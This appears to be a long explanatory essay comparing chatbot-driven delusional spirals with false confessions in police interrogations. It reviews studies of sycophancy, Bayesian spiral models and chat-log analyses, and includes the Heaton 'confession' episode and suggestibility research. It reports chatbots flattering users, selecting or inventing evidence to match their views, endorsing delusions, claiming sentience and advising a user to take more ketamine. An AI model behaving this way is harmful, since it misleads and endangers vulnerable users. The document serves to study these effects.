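Tuning a chatbot on people's ratings can make it sycophantic even if the raters have no strong preference for flattery. Suppose one answer calls a user's business plan promising and another, equally well written, says it will lose money. If people rate the first slightly higher on average, the tuning favors praise whether or not the plan is any good. A small preference can have a large effect when it is repeated over many ratings. Raters could correct this by marking down false praise, but only if they notice that it is false.

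Chatbots can become flattering without anyone intending it. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) add in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that people spend more time with agreeable chatbots, which gives companies a commercial reason not to correct the bias toward agreement.

A detective rewards a suspect for accepting the detective's story, whereas chatbot users have first rewarded the chatbot, through their ratings, for accepting theirs. The chatbot then praises the users in conversation.

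As a rough estimate of how common sycophancy is, Chandra and colleagues cite 2025 measurements that found it in 50% to 70% of responses across a range of leading models. Developers have since replaced many of those models, so the figure may be too high or too low for the chatbots people use now. The more recent tests in *DelusionEval* don't provide an updated rate, because they looked for behavior typical of spirals rather than measuring how often sycophancy occurs.

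### What agreement does to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested the effect on people in two experiments with 1,604 participants. In the first, participants read about a conflict between people and then a randomly assigned AI response, which either affirmed what the user had done or gave the judgment most people would give. In the second, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic versions left people more convinced they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship.

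This is good evidence that agreement can change a judgment, because the researchers decided who received it. But the judgment was about blame in a dispute, where the user supplies all the facts and usually starts out favoring himself. Becoming more certain that your sister was unreasonable is a much smaller change than coming to believe you have discovered a new kind of mathematics.

Agreement can also distort what people learn about the world. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports theoretical and experimental results showing that when an AI chooses information to fit a user's hypothesis, the user becomes more confident but gets no closer to the truth. Suppose a hidden rule allows any three rising numbers, and someone guesses that it allows only rising even numbers. An agreeable helper offers 2, 4, 6 and then 10, 12, 14, which both follow the rule. If the helper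 had picked these examples at random from everything the rule allows, seeing only even numbers would be unlikely unless the guess were correct, and the guesser would be right to grow more confident. But because the helper picked them to match the guess, they give no evidence about whether odd numbers are allowed.

A newer experiment, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), found no such effect on confidence. People discussed everyday questions with an AI that had one of four personas: objective, standard, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, but the rise did not differ significantly between personas. Discussing the question may have been enough to make people more confident, regardless of the AI's persona.

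The discussions averaged only 3.4 exchanges, so the experiment can't rule out an effect in longer ones. However, participants rated the objective persona's respect for them at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. If people also rate objective answers lower when they evaluate a chatbot for its developer, the chatbot will become more sycophantic, even if a few agreeable replies do little to change anyone's mind.

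### A spiral without bad reasoning

It would be natural to think that only a careless or vain person could be misled by a flatterer. Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test this. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, which means that she revises her beliefs exactly as the laws of probability require. The model makes these assumptions:

- There is one question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model they are safe, and the user starts out at 50% for each.
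- In each round, the user states an opinion. She picks it at random in proportion to her belief, so if she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
- The chatbot has two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false one.
- An impartial reply passes on one piece at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and invents it if necessary.
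- The user assumes that every reply is impartial.

Suppose the user says she is worried about vaccines, and the chatbot replies with a report of a severe allergic reaction. She calculates that she would hear such a report with probability 3/5 if vaccines were dangerous and 2/5 if they were safe, so she multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by the ratio, 1.5. The odds go from 1 to 1.5, and her belief goes from 50% to 60%. A second report raises the odds to 2.25 and the belief to 69%. Once she has heard twelve more reports suggesting danger than suggesting safety, she is over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous.

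Each step is small and correctly calculated. But at 60% she is more likely to raise the same worry again, so the chatbot is more likely to support it again. The chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything. If she had happened to begin by saying that vaccines were safe, the same process would probably have led her toward the truth.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Half of the users became at least 99% sure of the false answer when the chatbot was always sycophantic, compared with almost none when it was impartial. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, false certainty was significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer users than the sycophantic one, so the harm came partly from matching the evidence to the user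 and not only from the falsehoods.

Next, they prevented the chatbot from inventing anything, but it could still choose which of its two true pieces of evidence to mention. Under the model's assumptions, a chatbot that never lies can still support a false worry in 64% of rounds, because at least one of the two pieces supports it. A piece picked at random would do so in only 40% of rounds. Spirals became rarer but still increased with sycophancy. Costello and his colleagues found the same weakness when GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories with mostly accurate claims.

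### How much the model proves

The first result is weaker than the phrase "ideal Bayesian" suggests, because the user reasons perfectly but from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues therefore tested a second user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is as she goes along.

She did much better. The risk was significantly raised only when between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic, because she could detect sycophancy that was more frequent than that. A chatbot that selected true facts was more dangerous for her than one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

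Her remaining risk is also small. A person whose probabilities are accurate can't often be 99% sure of something false. She will become that sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that a small percentage of a billion users is still a great many people, but their model also suggests that knowing about sycophancy is a valuable protection for someone who uses the knowledge properly.

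People who suspect that a chatbot is flattering them may still trust it. Brooks suspected that ChatGPT was hyping him up and carried on. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He also came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him, but his delusions continued. In several studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy trusted it less, but others thought the agreement was justified or even liked it.

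The model differs from real life in two other ways, with opposite effects. Its user hears only from the chatbot, while Brooks could have asked a mathematician at any time, so the model is too pessimistic in this respect. Its user also voices an idea only in proportion to how strongly she believes it. In the model, someone who gave himself a one-in-a-thousand chance of having made a historic discovery would hardly ever mention it, so the chatbot would have little opportunity to encourage him. Real people bring up exciting ideas because they would be wonderful if true, however unlikely they seem. A spiral may therefore start more easily than the model predicts, even if it is harder to sustain.

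### When the chatbot confesses

In the model, the chatbot gives way to the user in every sycophantic reply. Paul Heaton's attempt to make ChatGPT confess to hacking his email and sending texts to his contacts shows how far a chatbot can give way. According to The Intercept, ChatGPT correctly denied the accusation and kept denying it when Heaton said that things would go better if it confessed.

ChatGPT made concessions only after Heaton cited the invented findings, which he had attributed to a real OpenAI employee. Its replies then indicated that the accusation was impossible but that it couldn't disprove his claims, and Heaton negotiated a statement that it would endorse.

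The final statement is more cautious than the word "confession" suggests. It says that an OpenAI investigation had concluded that a system linked to the session sent the texts, and adds, "I accept this conclusion." This is an inference from what the questioner had said, as was Reilly's remark that it really looked like he did it. Whether or not ChatGPT believed anything, it complied in the ordinary sense of going along with a request. Heaton ran a single informal session, so it is unclear whether the false evidence was necessary or whether ChatGPT would have endorsed a cautious statement if he had asked politely.

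Heaton knew that he had invented the investigation. But suppose a frightened user sincerely believed that ChatGPT had hacked his email. If he accused it, explained his reasons and pressed for an answer, he might get an admission from the apparent culprit. He would have no obvious way to see that the admission only repeated his own suspicion. The same thing can happen with a theory of physics. A user suggests that his equation explains gravity, the chatbot goes along with it, and he takes the reply as a second opinion.

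In this respect, the user resembles the detective more than the suspect. Kassin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers led some participants to presume a suspect guilty before questioning him. These interrogators asked more incriminating questions and pushed harder for a confession. The suspects became defensive, and people who listened to the tapes judged them guilty even when they were innocent. The interrogators' suspicion had helped create the evidence for it. A user can create such evidence much more easily with a chatbot that tends to agree, because the chatbot doesn't have to be pressured first.

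### Approval without fear

Chatbots' tendency to agree with people makes these conversations feel different from interrogations, but it doesn't invalidate the comparison, because approval in both depends on what the person says. The police treated Miller gently when he moved toward their story. A chatbot user gets praise and supporting evidence for the idea he has just suggested, and seldom hears the case against it unless he asks. The difference, at least at the beginning, is that the user chooses the story himself, whereas the police chose the story in Miller's case.

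Simple agreement doesn't explain everything that happened to Brooks. When he asked if ChatGPT was just hyping him up, it reassured him, whereas a chatbot that echoed his latest message might have admitted that it was. His question may have read as a request for reassurance, or weeks of earlier praise in the context may have outweighed one moment of doubt. Either way, the conversation was by then biased toward one story, as an interrogation is from the start.

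Fear plays a much smaller part in chatbot conversations than in interrogations. Minimization works largely because the suspect faces punishment and the detective seems to offer a lighter one. A chatbot user faces no punishment for disagreeing, so approval has to work by making the belief itself attractive or credible rather than by making a threat seem smaller. Some users become frightened, as Torres presumably was when he thought he was trapped in a false universe, but their fear comes from the story they have come to believe and not from how the chatbot treats them.

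A chatbot user's agreement is more likely to be sincere than a suspect's, because the user is not under pressure to agree. A suspect who says "maybe I did it" after hours of shouting may only want the shouting to stop, whereas a user who tells a chatbot that he has solved physics gains nothing by pretending to believe it.

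## How a false story grows between two speakers

Reilly's confession came to include a razor, and Brooks's formula led to a tractor beam. Sincere belief doesn't explain where such details come from. In both cases, the other speaker kept the conversation going, and the story grew as they talked.

### From "I did it" to a full account

A bare admission is of limited use to the police, because a man who says only "I did it" may be protecting someone or may just want to sleep. Investigators therefore then ask how, when and with what. Gudjonsson calls the resulting account the "post-admission narrative", a term he takes from Leo and Ofshe. A guilty person can supply this account from memory, but an innocent person needs another source, and the nearest one is the questioner. Contamination occurs when details pass from the questioner to the suspect and later seem to have come from the suspect.

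Police reveal details of a crime to a suspect most directly through leading questions. If a detective asks whether the suspect threw the knife in the river, the suspect learns that there was a knife and that the police are interested in a river. He can also learn the layout of the rooms from a visit to the crime scene.

Contamination is harder to notice when the suspect guesses and the detective corrects him. Suppose an innocent man can think of eight possible weapons, four sharp and four blunt. He says it was something sharp, and the detective shakes his head, which leaves the four blunt ones. Two more reactions that each rule out half the remaining weapons will leave him with one, though the detective has never named it. A detective who is sure of the man's guilt may sincerely believe he has watched a liar gradually admit the truth.

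Once the suspect has the right answer, he may have to repeat it to another officer, then in writing, then on video. The answer becomes more fluent and probably more familiar each time, so it can start to feel like a memory.

The story also grows through small commitments. Stephen Miller accepted that drugs had affected his memory, and then that he could have been at the scene. Once a suspect accepts that he could have been there, an interviewer can reasonably ask where he would have stood and what he would have seen. The suspect never has to accept the whole story at once, but to go back he has to withdraw what he has already said and explain why he said it.

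The finished statement includes the suspect's final answers but leaves out his wrong guesses. Unless the police recorded the whole session, it will look to a jury as if he knew what the weapon was all along.

### Garrett's 40 confessions

In *The Substance of False Confessions* (2010), the legal scholar Brandon Garrett studied 40 people who had confessed to crimes and were later cleared by DNA evidence. All but two had given detailed, accurate accounts of the crimes. Garrett concludes that, because they were innocent, someone must have told them the details, most likely during the interrogation.

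Writers on confessions report the figure of 38 differently. According to Gudjonsson, investigators in 38 of the 40 cases (95%) claimed that they had carefully avoided leading questions and that the suspect had volunteered key details. But Alceste, Jones and Kassin (2020) say that the police testified in 27 of the 38 cases that they had not leaked facts. The safest reading is that 38 confessions contained such details, and that in at least 27 of these cases the police denied in court that they had supplied them.

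The denials may have been sincere. ABA Journal's *False Confessions Often Filled with Details Supplied, Perhaps Unwittingly, by Police* notes that it isn't clear whether the contamination was intentional. A detective who has worked on a murder for a month may not remember which facts he has mentioned, especially if he thinks the suspect already knew them.

The 95% probably overstates how detailed false confessions usually are. Everyone in the study had been convicted, and a vague or inaccurate confession is less likely to convince a jury, so many such confessions would not have entered Garrett's sample. Twenty-six of the 40 people were also under 18, mentally disabled, or both. Still, the cases show that accurate inside knowledge is much weaker evidence of guilt than it seems. A better test is whether the suspect can tell the police something they don't already know and can then check, such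 as where the weapon is.

### When several people tell the same story

The Icelandic investigations show that contamination can make several innocent people agree with one another. In early 1976, Erla Bolladóttir named four men connected with a Reykjavik nightclub in the disappearance of Geirfinnur. Two other suspects, Sævar Ciesielski and Kristján Vidarsson, also implicated the four. Unfounded rumors about the club had circulated for more than a year, and in Gudjonsson's assessment the investigators were already interested in the men and manipulated Bolladóttir into naming them. If so, the three accusations had a common source and were hardly better evidence than one.

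The four men had lawyers, and none of them confessed. The police released them in May 1976 and turned on the people who had accused them.

Iceland's Supreme Court made a similar mistake. The police had taken the witness to see the apartment where the other man had supposedly died, and the court gave weight to the witness's "special knowledge" of the place without mentioning the visit. Decades later, a commission reviewing the convictions still thought it unlikely that so many innocent people would have confessed in similar ways. Gudjonsson replies that 38 of the 125 false-confession cases collected by Drizin and Leo involved more than one false confessor, and that the police can use one confession to extract the next.

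None of the six people convicted could say where the bodies were. The bodies' location was the most important detail that the investigators didn't know and so couldn't have given them.

### How expectations confirm themselves

In the experiment on presumed guilt described earlier, published in 2003, Saul Kassin and two colleagues had 52 people question 52 others about a mock theft. Questioners who expected guilt let their suspicion shape their questions, which made even innocent suspects sound guilty without anyone needing to lie. These questioners pressed hardest when the suspect was innocent, perhaps because they mistook a truthful denial for stubbornness.

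The experiment was about impressions of guilt, so it doesn't show how particular details get into a confession. But the same process could easily add them. A detective who thinks the killer came in through the window will ask about the window and be more satisfied with answers that mention it.

### Contamination in both directions

In an interrogation, the police know facts about a real crime that an innocent suspect doesn't, so most of the details come from the police. In a delusional spiral, there are no facts about the awakened machine or the revolutionary formula, and the user and the chatbot can both supply details.

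Moore and colleagues' cases include examples of each. One user asked for mind-blowing insights into philosophy and reality, and the chatbot responded with a new physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two then developed together. The chatbot's incorrect explanation of physics led another user to believe that they had invented a way to see into the future, and the user decided to notify space agencies. A third case began with a screenplay. The user had the chatbot play a recurring character, and fell in love with it after it produced love letters.

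A user can mistake a chatbot's echo of his own idea for a second opinion. This is contamination with the roles reversed, since the details pass from the user to the chatbot and later seem to have come from the chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues borrow the phrase "single-person echo chamber" for this.

A new conversation usually clears the context, but some users carry the story over themselves. One of Moore's participants asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another, revising it along the way. The chatbot eventually claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". The user had started each conversation with text asking for the personality, so its appearance in ten of them would not be ten independent observations, although it could look that way. The agreement between the conversations would mean as little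 as the agreement between the three Icelandic accusers.

Users can also discard replies they don't like. ChatGPT lets them request another answer, or edit an earlier message and continue from there, so the exported record of a conversation is a branching tree. Moore and colleagues had to choose one branch of each tree to analyze. Someone who rejects three cautious answers and keeps the enthusiastic fourth is acting much like a detective who keeps only the correct guess, and neither final transcript shows what was discarded. It is unclear how often people in spirals do this.

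### What the logs of 19 users contain

Moore and colleagues recruited participants between September 2025 and January 2026 through a survey, public announcements, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group. Many of the participants came from that group. Reporters had investigated some of the cases and confirmed the real-life events described in the logs, which makes it less likely that those users were only playing a game.

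The logs contain 4,761 conversations. Half had 14 messages or fewer, and the longest had 5,067. Two of the 19 people account for nearly half of all the messages.

The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 labels, such as "the user demonstrates delusional thinking". A language model then scored how well each label fitted each message, using the three messages before it as context. To check the model's work, the researchers judged 20 messages for each label themselves, with three people rating each message. The last column of the table shows how often most raters agreed with a label the model had applied.

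| Label | Share of that speaker's messages | Raters agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or the ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User implies that the chatbot is sentient | 20.6% | 7 of 12 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

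The figure for grand significance is probably much too high, while the one for claims of sentience looks fairly reliable. The raters also often disagreed. Their agreement over all the labels was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because it can be hard to tell from one message whether someone believes what he is writing.

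The share of messages that endorsed delusions was about twice as high for chatbots as for users. This doesn't show that the chatbots were leading the users. Chatbot replies tend to be long, which leaves more room for at least one delusional statement, and a user's short question can prompt a page of mysticism.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also continued for longer after either side expressed romantic interest. On average, more than twice as many messages followed as after other messages at the same relative point in a conversation.

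The analysis compared messages from different people without adjusting for how long each person's conversations usually were, so it can't establish that romance keeps people talking. If the users who fell in love with a chatbot also tended to have the longest conversations, the same pattern would appear even if a declaration of love had no effect on how long they kept talking.

### Four directions of influence

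Much the same team used these logs to estimate who was influencing whom. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, reduced each message to a yes or no: did it endorse a delusion? They then asked how well earlier messages predicted later ones. Influence could run in four directions:

- from the chatbot to the user, which they call belief reinforcement
- from the user to the chatbot, or belief mirroring
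- from the user's earlier messages to the user's later ones, or belief entrenchment
- from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones, or self-consistency maintenance

In each direction, a delusional message adds to a store of influence, which then fades. The store is updated each time the person or chatbot being influenced is about to speak:

z(now) = e^(−λ) × [z(before) + u]

Here z is the accumulated influence and u is the number of new delusional messages. The decay rate, λ, determines how quickly the influence fades. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for the influence to fall by half, and equals 0.693 divided by λ.

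The model multiplies z by a strength, β, and adds the result to the speaker's starting tendency to endorse delusions. It adds them in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so that the resulting probability stays between 0% and 100%. The table gives the estimates for an average participant and the average contribution of each direction across all conversations.

| Direction | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average contribution in log-odds |
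|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Mehta and colleagues also fitted a simpler model in which the chatbot copied the user but did not influence them. This model predicted the messages significantly less well. But with about 180,000 user messages, even a small influence would be statistically significant, so the size of the estimates matters more than the significance test.

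### What 1.25 means in practice

For an average participant who has not yet seen or written anything delusional in a conversation, the model's starting value is −2.98, or a 4.8% chance that the participant's next message endorses a delusion. Suppose the chatbot then sends one delusional message.

In the equation, the influence of 1.25 fades once before it first counts. With a decay rate of 0.86, 42% of it remains by the user's next message, so it adds 1.25 × 0.42, or 0.53, to the log-odds of −2.98. The log-odds become −2.45 and the chance rises to 7.9%, compared with about 15% if the full 1.25 were added. If nothing else delusional happens, the chance is about 6.0% at the message after that and 5.3% at the next.

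By the same calculation, one delusional message from the user raises the chance of a delusional reply from the chatbot from 7.1% to about 21%, and the chance drops back to about 9% one reply later. The user therefore has a larger immediate effect on the chatbot than the chatbot has on the user. The chatbot's effect is larger only from about the third message, when both effects are small.

One message has little effect, but the effects of many can accumulate. If the chatbot endorsed a delusion before every user message for a long time, the average user's chance of endorsing one would level off at about 11%, as long as the user had never done so earlier in the conversation. If the user had also been endorsing delusions in every message, the chance would be about 72%. In this model, then, the chatbot's direct effect is modest, and a conversation becomes strongly delusional only when the user's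 own earlier statements add to it. This fits the idea of small commitments, although a person with a fixed delusion would also keep repeating it without any help.

The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four on average. It raised the odds of a delusional reply at least sevenfold in about a quarter of chatbot messages, while the user's influence on himself had an effect that large in fewer than 3% of user messages. One likely reason is that the chatbot's earlier endorsement stays in the context word for word, while a person may forget what he said or feel embarrassed by it later.

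Mehta and colleagues argue that consistency was a bigger factor in these spirals than sycophancy, which gets most of the blame in public discussion. They also argue that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after it has endorsed something false.

### What the influence model can't show

Mehta and colleagues found that chatbot messages help to predict what users write next. This doesn't prove that the messages influence users, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that it would be unethical to test for causation by drawing people into long delusional episodes.

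A change of topic could produce some of the pattern. When a user moves from recipes to the nature of consciousness, both the user and the chatbot may send more delusional messages for the next hour. One delusional message would then help to predict the next, even if neither speaker was persuading the other.

The labels could add to this by creating an apparent influence where there was none. The language model that applied them had the three previous messages as context, so a delusional message from the chatbot might have made it more likely to label an ambiguous reply from the user as delusional. The check included only 12 user messages that the model had labeled delusional, and most of the human raters rejected that label for about a third of them.

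The estimates are also biased in the other direction, because the model resets all influence to zero at the start of each conversation, while users remember what the chatbot told them in earlier ones. The estimates therefore omit any effect that builds up over weeks, either in users' minds or in text they paste from one conversation to the next.

The team's method of choosing logs left out people who considered a strange idea for an evening and then dropped it, so the sample includes only loops that kept going. Ten of the 19 users mostly used GPT-4o, one mostly used GPT-5, and the model is unknown for the other eight, so the results may describe one unusually agreeable product. Newer models still show some of the same behavior in *DelusionEval*, but nobody knows whether their influence would have the same strength or half-life.

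Finally, as with a signed confession, the labels describe what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed.

### A chatbot talking to itself

Dohnány and colleagues avoided the ethical problem by simulating the user. They had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a person with some degree of paranoia, and another play a chatbot with one of six personalities, from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Every conversation began with the user saying that his team hadn't invited him to lunch and wondering whether this was intentional. It then ran for ten turns. A third copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

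Across 300 conversations, more paranoia in one speaker's message predicted more in the other's next message. After adjusting for how paranoid each speaker had already been, the coefficient was 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user. As in the real logs, the user had the somewhat larger immediate effect.

This is reasonable evidence about the chatbot, which did adapt to a paranoid user in unhelpful ways, but much weaker evidence about people, because a language model also played the user. Language models tend to continue in the direction of the text they are given, so two of them might well drift toward paranoia together even if a human would have become bored, laughed, or asked a colleague about the lunch. The researchers had also instructed some of the copies to be paranoid or to encourage paranoia. And because the same model rated the messages, any quirk in how it writes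 about suspicion could also affect how it rates suspicion. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that we can learn little about human thinking from simulated users, and present the results as groundwork for studies with real people.

### Cause or content?

Some psychiatrists doubt that chatbots cause delusions. Mehta and colleagues set out to test the view that a chatbot supplies only the subject matter of a delusion, and that its replies have little or no effect on the course of the illness. On this view, the person would have become deluded in much the same way whatever the chatbot wrote.

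History gives this view some support. In 1919, the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described a patient's delusion about an "influencing machine" with invisible wires connected to her bed. Few people would say that wires made her ill, or that radio and television caused the later delusions about them. People who are becoming psychotic look for an explanation of what is happening to them, and that explanation tends to involve whatever technology is around.

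The influence model doesn't refute this. Suppose a man is already losing touch with reality, and the chatbot tells him that it is conscious. His next message is about its consciousness, so it counts as delusional. Without the chatbot's claim, he might have written about dinner while privately worrying that his neighbors were spying on him. The chatbot has changed what he wrote, and perhaps what his delusion is about, without making him more deluded.

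The view is harder to defend if it means that chatbots have no effect on belief. In the randomized experiments on conspiracy theories, a few messages from a chatbot considerably changed ordinary people's beliefs. Those theories were much less strange than most delusions, and the participants had chosen ones they were unsure about. But an influence that works on undecided people probably doesn't disappear completely in someone who is beginning to take a delusional idea seriously.

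Mehta and colleagues suggest a view between these two, that a chatbot could turn a harmless idea into a serious one by increasing conviction and preoccupation, even if it didn't plant the idea. Many healthy people have odd or slightly paranoid ideas. Whether a delusion is a clinical problem depends on how convinced the person is, how much it preoccupies him and how much distress it causes. A man who suspects for an afternoon that he has found a new law of physics is in a very different position from one who has discussed it for 300 hours.

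False confessions seldom raise the question of whether the person would have formed the belief anyway. Reilly would very probably not have decided that week that he had killed his mother if nobody had accused him. When a chatbot user brought the idea himself, it is much harder to say what would have happened without the chatbot.

AI companies could learn more without trying to make anyone deluded. When they introduce a less agreeable model, they could give it to randomly chosen users first and compare how many people in each group develop delusional conversations over the following months. If fewer people using the new model did, the old one must have been doing more than supplying the subject matter. If the numbers were the same and only the topics differed, the skeptics would have a much stronger case. The companies would need a better measure than the labels in the chat-log studies, though,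 because people might keep their delusions to themselves when the chatbot is less agreeable.

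## Which people are more vulnerable

Most people who use an agreeable chatbot for months do not become deluded, and many innocent suspects go through hours of questioning without confessing. Psychologists have spent about forty years trying to measure what makes some innocent suspects more likely to confess than others. Research on vulnerable chatbot users is much newer and consists largely of counts of psychiatric patients, so the findings are hard to compare directly.

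### A test of suggestibility

In the 1980s Gudjonsson developed two parallel tests, the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scales. They measure interrogative suggestibility, the tendency to accept what a questioner suggests or to change an answer after criticism. The examiner reads out a short story and asks the person to repeat it. About 40 to 50 minutes later, the examiner asks 20 questions about the story. Five are neutral, and 15 mislead by implying details that were not in the story. The Yield score is the number of misleading questions the person goes along with.

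The examiner then tells the person that they have made several mistakes and should try to do better, and asks all 20 questions again. The Shift score is the number of answers that change. Yield 2 is the number of misleading questions the person accepts this time. The total score is the first Yield score plus the Shift score, with a maximum of 35.

Suppose the story is about a woman who loses her suitcase at a railway station, and the interviewer asks whether the suitcase was brown or black, although the story didn't mention its color. A participant says it was brown and accepts four other false details, so her Yield score is 5. After the criticism, she drops one false detail, accepts two new ones and changes her answer to a neutral question. She now accepts six false details, so her Yield 2 score is 6, and she has changed four answers, so her Shift score is 4. Her total is her first Yield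 score plus her Shift score, or 9, which is about average for the Icelandic prisoners in one large study.

Someone else could reach the same total with a Yield of 1 and a Shift of 8, resisting leading questions but giving way when criticized. Kassin and colleagues report that Yield depends mainly on cognitive factors, while Shift is more social and is associated with anxiety and low self-esteem. The interviewer's manner also seems to affect the two scores differently. Bain and Baxter (2000) tested 56 people and found higher Shift scores among those with an abrupt interviewer than among those with a friendly one. Bain and Baxter suggest that a person's first answers to leading questions are more stable.

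Suggestibility scores can also depend on how the person feels about the examiner. Engin Raghip, one of three men wrongly convicted in a London murder case, had an average score when an expert tested him before his trial. Gudjonsson tested him twice in 1988 and found him abnormally suggestible. Raghip had been very suspicious of the first expert, who had annoyed him. Gudjonsson's research on how suspicion and anger affect suggestibility helped Raghip win his appeal in 1991.

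### Suggestibility and compliance

A suspect may agree that there was a knife because the detective's question has made him think so, which is suggestibility, or because he is afraid to argue, which is compliance. Gudjonsson measures compliance with a separate questionnaire of 20 true-or-false statements, such as "I give in easily to people when I am pressured." It covers the wish to please others and to avoid conflict. Because people rate themselves, a defendant who hopes to discredit his confession could exaggerate his compliance.

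The Yield score doesn't separate the two traits cleanly, because a participant may say "brown" just to be cooperative. A later addition to the test, which measures delayed suggestibility, separates them better. The examiner asks the person to retell the story a week later and counts the false details that came from the questions. Nobody is asking about the suitcase's color by then, so a participant who mentions a brown suitcase probably remembers one.

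### Do the scores predict false confessions?

In *The link between suggestibility, compliance, and false confessions* (2021), Otgaar, Schell-Leugers and colleagues pooled the studies that had compared suggestibility and compliance scores in people who did and did not confess falsely. They express each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

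All the experiments used the computer-crash task. Participants who signed the false confession were more suggestible than those who refused (d = 0.33, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.55). A randomly chosen signer would have a higher suggestibility score than a randomly chosen refuser about 59% of the time. The difference in compliance was smaller (d = 0.12) and could be due to chance.

In field studies of suspects and prisoners who said they had confessed falsely, the differences were much larger, at 1.09 for suggestibility and 1.28 for compliance. A d of 1.09 would raise that 59% to about 78%. But the result depended heavily on the comparison group.

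| Comparison group | Suggestibility (d) | Compliance (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects who kept denying the crime | 2.66 | not measured |
| Suspects who resisted questioning (two studies) | 1.42 and 1.98 | 2.20 and 1.98 |
| Other forensic cases | 0.68 | 1.13 |
| Forensic patients | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Other Icelandic prisoners | 0 | 0.33 |

The largest differences come from comparisons with people who had withstood police questioning, who are presumably more resistant to pressure than the average suspect. The comparison with ordinary prisoners, from the largest study, shows no difference in suggestibility. These comparison groups are so different that averaging the results is not very informative.

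The field figures have other problems. Nobody had verified that the confessions were false, so some of the "false confessors" may have been guilty people who regretted confessing. They also took the tests after confessing, when a conviction or a long dispute might have made them more anxious. Gudjonsson, who designed the scales, wrote or co-wrote all five studies.

However, the experiments may understate the effect. Healthy students tend to score low on both scales, which makes differences between them harder to detect, and a crashed computer puts little pressure on them. The true effect of suggestibility is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

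The evidence conflicts on whether the scores predict who comes to believe the accusation, which matters more for a comparison with chatbots. In the experiments, Otgaar and colleagues found an average difference of 0.00 for suggestibility and 0.09 for compliance between participants who believed they had hit the key and those who didn't. But the suggestibility average combines only two studies with opposite results, −0.42 in one with 34 students and 0.42 in one with 219. Giving more weight to the larger study would make the average positive. Among the Icelandic prisoners, suggestibility was related to internalized false confessions but not to false confessions as a whole.

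### People who distrust their memories in general

Some people doubt their memories all the time, even when nobody is questioning them, a tendency psychologists call trait memory distrust. In one form, people worry about forgetting things that happened, and in the other, they worry about remembering things that didn't.

Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni (2026) studied how two forms of trait memory distrust, omission and commission, relate to suggestibility. They gave 229 Italian adults a questionnaire for each form, the compliance scale and the full suggestibility test, including the retelling a week later. The table gives correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Positive numbers mean that people with more distrust or compliance also tended to be more suggestible.

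| | Yield | Yield 2 | Shift | False details a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust: false remembering | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Distrust: forgetting | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Compliance | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.17 | −0.03 |

People who thought they were prone to false memories accepted more misleading details and repeated more of them a week later, but they did not change their answers significantly more after criticism. Worrying about forgetting was related only to changing answers after criticism. Compliant people accepted more false details during the questioning but didn't remember more of them afterward, which supports the distinction between going along with something and believing it. Gudjonsson and colleagues had expected compliance to be related to memory distrust, as it was in earlier research, but it was unrelated to either fear of false memories or worry about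 forgetting.

The correlation of 0.33 between memory distrust and Yield is modest, accounting for only about 11% of the differences between people in Yield. Those who distrusted their memories also recalled slightly less of the story, so their doubts were partly justified, but the correlation remained after the researchers adjusted for recall. The participants were volunteers, three-quarters of them women, and had no personal stake in the story.

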